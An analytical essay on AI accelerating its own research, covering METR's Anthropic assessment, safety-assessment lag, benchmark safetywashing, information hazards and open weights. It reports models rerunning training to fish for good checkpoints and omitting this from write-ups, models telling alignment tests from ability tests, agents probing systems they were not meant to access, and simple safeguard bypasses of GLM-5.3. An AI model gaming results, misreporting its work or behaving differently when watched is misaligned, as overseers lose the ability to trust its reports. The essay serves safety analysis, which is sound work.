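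People still contribute most by choosing what to work on. Anthropic says that Claude matches skilled people at running an experiment someone has specified, but lags behind them in choosing goals. It also says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. These claims are consistent if the few decisions people still make are the most important ones.

Someone also has to check the results. Self-improvement worked first in mathematics and programming because computers can check the answers, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 says verification limits how far it can go. Weco's agent, for example, produced some speed-ups that turned out to be false. Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be good. METR's *Notes* for March 2026 report that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that recent agents wrote and that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

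Computing power also limits the loop, because a laboratory with ten times as many ideas still has a limited number of chips to test them on. Some experiments take weeks no matter how quickly an agent writes the code. Suppose a project needs four weeks of coding and analysis and six weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks instead of ten, which is only about 1.6 times faster.

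### The condition for acceleration

Better AI does more research, but discoveries get harder to make because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Economists summarize this with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and cumulative research input is all the research done so far.

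Suppose AI does all the research, and does it at a rate proportional to software efficiency. To double efficiency, cumulative input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did, but the AI that does it works twice as fast. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, they get longer and progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the work. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

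| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 24 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 26 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 32 months |
| 1 | 1 | 36 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 84 months |
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 142 months |

With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Software efficiency has some limit, so the formula can describe only the early part of an explosion.

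Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. The table's top and bottom rows use the ends of Davidson and Houlden's range, and they differ by almost ten years over three doublings.

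These estimates have to rely on periods when people did the research, and nobody kept good records of how much research went into each gain. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power also grew together, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models. The value of r would also presumably fall as software approached its limit.

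The assumption that research input grows in step with software efficiency is also doubtful, because better software doesn't increase the number of chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Under that formula, doubling the labour while computing power stays fixed multiplies research input by only √2, or about 1.41. In the calculation above, each doubling of software efficiency would then take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. With r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before, instead of 11% less time.

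However, more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. If small experiments are a good guide to how large models behave, the condition moves back towards r > 1. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly full size, it stays closer to r > 2.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. These staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

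METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

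The estimate is more uncertain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The benchmarks also have fewer hard questions left, and it's unclear how well progress on tasks with definite answers carries over to messier work.

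In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. Such a jump might come from one discovery or a larger model, and it might not happen again. dprkay accepts that a jump alone can't explain the data, so even on this reading growth has accelerated somewhat.

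#### How much of it is due to AI

Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra unit. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

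Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024. Those models work through a problem at length before answering, a technique that people invented. A faster trend alone therefore does not show that AI is doing the research, which is why METR's inside evidence matters so much.

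Most of that evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, and in a race withholding the information may even be a safety precaution, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%. METR also says much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in more than one way.

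Anthropic had mixed incentives in reporting how much AI speeds up its research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that it invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But its safety framework treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold, which gave it a reason to prefer a number below two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private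 report.

By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

#### What a doubling implies

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra supposes that better software and more training compute each used to add one unit of progress a year. If the total rises from two to four while compute still adds one, software must add three, so software progress has tripled. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, labour has sped up by the square of that, or nine times. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Cotra gets four to nine times, then settles on about ten because each new discovery takes more work than the last. Staff at Anthropic informally report that internal models make them about twelve times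 as productive.

The match is striking but probably unreliable, because squaring a number magnifies any error in it. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give a labour speed-up of about 3.2 before the final adjustment. People are also bad at judging their own productivity. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

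METR's result also doesn't show that r is above 1. When AI first starts doing a large share of the research, research input jumps and progress speeds up whatever r is. With a low r, the pace would then fall as discoveries became harder. The test is whether the pace keeps rising over the next year or two without faster growth in computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a continued rise, though Anthropic redacted the details.

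### How much AI labour OpenAI uses

In September 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its own AI use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from modest amounts at the start of the year. The heaviest tenth of users consumed more than $7,000 worth a day.

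These figures measure inputs to research, and the results could be large or small. For each researcher, 3.1 days of agent work add 31% to a day's output if each is worth a tenth of a researcher's day, and roughly quadruple it if each is worth a full one. Researchers who pay nothing for their agents may also assign them tasks they wouldn't have thought worth an hour of a colleague's time.

OpenAI said the same month that it had met its goal of building an automated research "intern", and it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

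### Research from start to finish

Tests of whether models can do a whole research project alone have gone much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to match a recent human discovery, a training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. With this technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper on this technique. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and instructions to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one.

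Sol's technique achieved 15% of the gain from the human technique, after correcting for how much it slowed training. Without that correction, the figure was 35%. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still fell short of the human result. A shortage of ideas therefore can't be the whole problem, since these models had trouble even with an idea they had probably seen.

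The models also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved partway through training). Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything such a model produced, which would use up some of the time it saves.

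Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. A second model working with different software failed in the same ways. As MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes, the team wrote down its predictions before the runs, which makes the results harder to explain away. Still, two projects are a very small sample, and people who have worked on a question for months may judge someone else's answer harshly.

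These results are consistent with METR's, because a tool can greatly speed up a researcher who chooses the questions and catches the mistakes, yet be useless without one. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The failures suggest that AI research still needs people for now, which limits how much AI can speed up its own progress. But both experiments used models from the summer of 2026, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

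### Why speed could be dangerous in itself

Suppose AI advances by one unit a year and a thorough safety assessment takes three months. When the assessors finish, the developer has moved 0.25 units beyond the model they studied. If progress doubles to two units a year and the assessment still takes three months, this gap grows to 0.5 units. A developer warned that the assessed model is dangerous would then be twice as far past the danger point, even if nobody had been more careless than before.

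Outside risk assessments can come out months after the date they cover. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. At twice the old pace, 113 days brings as much progress as seven and a half months used to. METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By the time the public could read that judgement, Anthropic had newer models.

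METR's review of the February report, published on 8 May, was similar. It found the report's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, largely because of what had come to light since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any report that the model had automated a key field of research. People can collect this kind of evidence only by first exposing themselves to the risk.

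Good assessments may also be taking longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If AI advanced by two units a year and an assessment took four months instead of three, AI would advance by 0.67 units instead of 0.5 before the assessment was finished.

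This argument doesn't apply to a developer that waits for the assessors before using a model, even internally, because it then has no unassessed advance, however fast its research goes. The danger comes from speed combined with unwillingness to wait, and the race models explain why a developer might be unwilling. Benchmark progress also isn't a direct measure of danger. Half a year's progress might make no difference to the harm a model could do, or it might give the model the ability to copy itself to other machines. The calculation does show how much more progress can happen before anyone has assessed it, which is a reason for the speed limits that some company leaders have proposed.

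### Whether safety work can keep up

The usual reply is that AI also speeds up safety research, which is true to some extent. METR used most of its free access to Anthropic's models to analyse data, and it could hardly have investigated the Hugging Face attack in the time it had without a model to read transcripts.

AI has to speed up assessment substantially for it to keep pace, though. If the pace of progress doubles, an assessment has to take half as long to keep the unassessed advance at 0.25 units. Let h be the share of the work that AI can't speed up, and let k be how many times faster it makes the rest. The assessment then takes h + (1 − h)/k of its old time, which must be no more than one half. If h is 20%, AI has to make the rest about 2.7 times faster. If h is 40%, it has to make the rest six times faster. If h is more than half, no speedup of the rest is enough. A better model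 does little to speed up some parts of an assessment like METR's, such as interviewing staff and arguing with a company about what may be published.

AI research has probably sped up most where a computer can check the results. Epoch AI cautions that tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Some safety work is easy to check, such as finding flaws in software or flagging an agent that has accessed the internet when it wasn't supposed to. But there's no set of correct answers for checking whether a model would behave well in a situation it has never met. If a model asked to improve a training method pursues good scores rather than real improvement, people can catch it by running the method again. If it does the same with a technique for making models honest, the mistake could be much harder to find. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that recent models were getting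 better at telling tests of their alignment from tests of their ability, often because the setting looked fake. Good behaviour in alignment tests is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

Developers would also have to devote enough of their faster research to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. And in the race models, a laboratory that gets better at safety research may simply go faster.

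Outside assessors have a further disadvantage because developers get to use their best models first. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies have stronger models than the public does and can run them with vastly more computing power. Assessors who rely on public models are therefore trying to keep up with researchers who use newer, unreleased ones.

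So the reply could turn out to be right, but acceleration alone doesn't make it right. Most safety work would have to be the kind that AI can do and people can check, and companies would have to pay for it and share their tools. Monitoring agents seems the most promising case, and working out whether a model has the right goals seems the least promising.

### How soon research might run without people

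Forecasts differ by more than a decade, partly because they concern different events. The earliest dates come from extending recent trends. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These calculations assume that the trends continue, so they can't show whether computing power or human judgement will change them.

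Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, according to Futu. Clark has seen data that outsiders haven't, but he also has a stake in a company whose value depends on rapid progress. In February, before the year's main evidence of acceleration appeared, METR's *Notes* presented a simple model by Thomas Kwa that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

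Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated r for Stockfish, expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, little more than two years after the debate was published, so the disagreement is smaller than the median dates suggest.

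Recent surprises have mostly favoured the earlier dates. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though its lowest plausible value, 1.3, matches the top of it.

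## What research rewards, publishes and releases

People still choose most AI research goals, even where models do much of the work, and they tend to choose goals that earn rewards. Companies reward products, and universities reward getting a result first, scoring highest and publishing fastest.

### Credit for being first

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. A researcher who spends three more months checking a method for dangers may lose that credit to someone who didn't check, while any harm from rushed work falls mostly on other people. The race between AI developers creates the same incentive to rush on a larger scale.

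The best evidence for this effect comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied researchers who work out the shapes of proteins. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and researchers finished those projects faster but did them less well. The pattern was weaker among groups that cared less about publishing first. Both groups used much the same technology, so the reward for publishing first probably caused the difference. Protein structures come with objective measures of quality, which most AI results lack, so the study would be hard to repeat for AI.

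The fear of coming second may also be exaggerated. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that papers beaten to publication received only about 20% fewer citations.

### Scores as the measure of success

Benchmarks give AI researchers an unusually simple way to decide who is ahead. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a benchmark combines a dataset with a single score, the highest scorers count as the state of the art, and public leaderboards encourage competition.

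Benchmarks affect which questions people study. A doctoral student needs results within months, and a benchmark supplies a ready-made problem, a score to beat and a result that reviewers can quickly understand. A student who asks whether a model would behave well if it had no sign that it was being watched has to invent a test first and then defend it. Problems with good benchmarks therefore attract more people, whose progress attracts still more. This can happen even if everyone involved cares about safety, as long as they prefer projects they can finish.

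### Why competition favours agents

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that competition between companies and between countries also pushes developers toward more autonomous AI systems. An agent that can run overnight does more work for a customer than one that needs approval for every step, so companies have a commercial reason to build it. Developers train such agents by rewarding them for reaching goals. Bengio and colleagues fear that this training will produce systems that try to preserve themselves and gain power, because staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal.

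The commercial half of this argument is stronger. For example, OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be persistent and work in teams, which are useful qualities in an agent. The evidence that such training leads to a drive for survival is weaker. The agents in that attack were trying to pass a test and showed little sign of trying to avoid being shut down.

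As an alternative, Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A forecast can change the event it predicts, as when an election forecast keeps voters at home, so a system trained to forecast accurately might learn to influence events. To prevent this, the designers would ask it to predict events in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

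A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was above a limit people had set. The limit would have to be low, because an agent may take thousands of actions and small risks add up.

The guardrail is probably the version most likely to survive competition, because a company could use it and still sell agents. If the market favors autonomy, a system that only answers questions will lose customers. Bengio and colleagues hope that a safer way to get AI's benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on limits.

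They also concede that someone could easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Their mathematical guarantee of safety holds only as computing power grows without limit, so any real system would only approximate it.

### When safety research makes models more capable

Much safety research also makes models more capable, so rewarding it may do less to redirect the field than expected. Training a model on people's preferences makes it better at following instructions, but it also makes a better product, partly because people prefer clever answers. The same is true of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise models on work that people can't fully check. A method that finds errors in a difficult proof could stop a model from misleading its supervisors, but developers could also use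 it to train the next model to write better proofs.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap between safety benchmarks and general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve ability tests into one capability score for each model, using a statistical method that finds the main way the models differ. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

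| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
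| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four benchmarks in the table therefore behaved much like more ability tests. A developer could train a larger model, report higher scores on them and present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not anyone intends to mislead. They criticise Google DeepMind for citing a bias benchmark that had a correlation of 76.8%.

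A safety benchmark can be useful even if its correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whether or not safety research caused the improvement. The study also compared different models, so it can't show that a safety technique does nothing for the model it is used on. QuALITY had the highest correlation, which is unsurprising because it was designed to test reading and oversight researchers borrowed it as practice material. The negative correlations are more worrying, because they suggest that general progress was making some safety problems worse.

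The models in that study, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are long out of date, but researchers have since found other ways for safety scores to mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 newer models on four safety benchmarks for agents. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents at work and decide which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches, with precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, which gives it

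F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690 without reading any of the records. Five of the 21 real models with valid results scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Another of the four benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did poorly on a test of hard science questions, scored as the safest of 18 models. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. It may have seemed safe on AgentHarm partly because it was bad at the tasks, since the score doesn't distinguish failing from refusing.

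*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) points out that a model can also raise its overall safety score by refusing more requests of every kind. Such scores already influence decisions about which models to release. The paper also shows that researchers can reproduce the results of several benchmarks with only 1% to 3% of the questions, which would let small laboratories and auditors test many more models.

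### One release is enough

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for true information whose spread can cause harm or help someone to cause it. Security fixes are an example. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the new code before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which the three and their colleagues had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, study such fixes. The model identified the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read the files on a user's computer.

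Mozilla has a good reason to publish its code, since other people can then check it. Developers likewise need papers on how to get around a model's safeguards so that they can repair them, but criminals can follow the same papers as instructions.

If several well-meaning groups could each release something, the most optimistic group decides for all of them whether it is released. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

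Suppose ten groups could each release the same dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.401,

or about 40%. To bring the total down to 5%, each group would have to reduce its own chance of a mistake to about 0.5%. Agreeing to consult would be easier. If nobody released the model until two of the ten groups thought it safe, the chance would fall to about 9%, even if every group remained as fallible as before.

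Groups can also be too cautious. If the model is safe, each group has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, and any group can veto the release, then they will block a harmless and perhaps useful model 40% of the time. The curse is therefore a reason for groups to pool their judgements, and it doesn't mean that silence is always best.

Real groups aren't independent, because they read the same papers and run the same tests, and this overlap would bring the chance of a bad release below 40%. But groups also differ in what they gain from a release, and a group that expects to gain a lot is more likely to be the optimistic one.

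### From GPT-2 to company secrecy

In February 2019 OpenAI broke with AI researchers' usual practice of publishing everything they could. It announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built and released a copy of about the same size, so OpenAI's caution had delayed public access to such a model by roughly six months.

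In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. This made thousands of researchers write about possible harms, but usually after they had finished the work. The organisers said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, and a year later they replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

Companies have since become much more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more, because a company would leave out the same details to hide them from rivals as from criminals. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) repeats Bostrom's warning that competitive pressure could make development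 entirely closed and prevent proper oversight.

Staged release has come back for models that are good at hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company gave access to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

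Four months after that announcement, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would have access in the meantime. Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

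Two weeks may be long enough to improve a filter, but it is far too short for the world to repair its software. The filters also worked poorly. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in this result. But the British government's testers at AISI also reported, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, that safeguards had barely impeded their tests of GLM-5.2, the previous version.

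### How far behind open-weight models are

How much time a company gains by withholding a model depends on how soon someone releases the weights of an equally capable one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this delay from an index of benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's delay was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and the delay grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

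The delay is longer for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average delay of about three months in an October 2025 analysis and four months in one from May 2026. But AISI found that the delay in hacking shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, found that model about six months behind overall but four months in hacking. The figures from Raschka and Barry suggest the opposite for later models. Differences in tests and models probably explain much of the disagreement.

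Raschka's three-month figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, but not to questions they have never seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

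For someone defending a computer network, though, an open-weight model can be dangerous even if it is behind the best closed one. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind on Barry's measure and could still break into Firefox.

### The case for openness

AISI, which worries about open weights, also describes their benefits well. People can adapt an open-weight model to their own work and run it on their own computers without sending data to its developer. Some safety research requires the weights because researchers need to look inside the model or change it. Researchers also don't need a company's permission to publish what they find.

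Open weights also make research easier to repeat. A company can change or withdraw the model behind its website at any time, which may make experiments on the old version impossible to check. Wang and colleagues used models through such services and warn that anyone repeating their tests will depend on systems whose versions outsiders cannot fully hold constant. Many academics could help by reporting more. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers misstate what AI can do, recommends that papers specify the model version and how the researchers got it to perform.

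According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to those whom a few closed-model companies select. Price also affects access. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. At the lowest price, both volunteers and criminals could afford to test a program many times.

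The defence argument is strongest for people who can repair their software quickly. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a hospital may need months to update old equipment. After a wave of serious security disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working". Both readings are plausible. A disclosure often means a defender found the flaw, so a count of disclosures alone can't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining more.

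Openness can also spread power. If a handful of companies hold the only powerful models, they decide who may study them, use them for defense or build on them. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI could greatly increase the concentration of power in society. But open weights don't remove the danger, since running a very large model takes expensive chips and training one takes far more of them.

The strongest argument against open weights is that nobody can take them back after release. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a safeguard, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that people who have copies of the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

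### What secrecy hides

Secrecy can slow the spread of a dangerous method, but it also hides evidence outsiders need to judge the danger. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report hid evidence of this kind.

Emery and colleagues give a reason to be more open about how capable each developer is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found that knowing developers' capabilities often makes a race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues show that this result depends on assuming that the slightest lead guarantees victory. When luck matters too, a developer gains less by cutting corners, and public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge. Luck surely plays some part in AI research, since nobody knows in advance which idea will work, so the older result is a weak argument for secrecy.

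Companies could publish reports of accidents and test results while keeping their weights and training methods private. A report that a model attacked a stranger's computer helps the public judge the risk and gives rivals almost nothing to copy. Publishing a method for training models to hack better would help rivals much more than it would inform the public.

Publishing evidence of a risk sometimes means revealing methods that others could use. The best proof that AI is speeding up research might be a description of the methods it discovered, which is what a competitor wants. A convincing warning about a new kind of attack may likewise have to explain how the attack works. And as long as a company decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish, it can withhold an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous, and outsiders won't know the difference.

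## Objections to treating research as the hazard

Limits on research apply before anyone knows what the research will produce, and many people think that is too early. Some say that only systems and their uses do harm. Others accept that research has dangers of its own but expect restraint to do more damage than it prevents.

### Regulating systems instead

The case for regulating AI systems rather than research starts from the claim that little AI research is dangerous. A training method that produces a model for attacking computer networks may also produce one for reading X-rays, so a rule about the method would burden many harmless projects to reach a few dangerous ones. Regulators can test a finished system, and if it harms someone, a court has a product, a victim and a company to hold responsible. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, holds a similar view. According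 to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, and he opposes a government approval process for models.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. That seems to refute this objection, but a system still did the damage, and lawmakers could write rules for any running model, including one that only researchers use. Such a law would be sensible, but anyone who supports it accepts much of the case for treating research as the hazard, because rules on how researchers must contain, monitor and stop a model during an experiment are rules about research practice.

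People make some decisions before there is a model to test, such as what training rewards, how fast to work and what to publish. The case for leaving research alone is strong for early ideas, whose uses nobody can predict, but weaker for large training runs. OpenAI's training, for example, rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't meant to access, and inspecting only the finished model would have been too late to prevent the habit.

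### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed whole economies. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They argue that an invention affects society only after people have built products on it and organisations have learned to use them. In their view, these later steps happen only as fast as institutions change, which gives society time to adapt.

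In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

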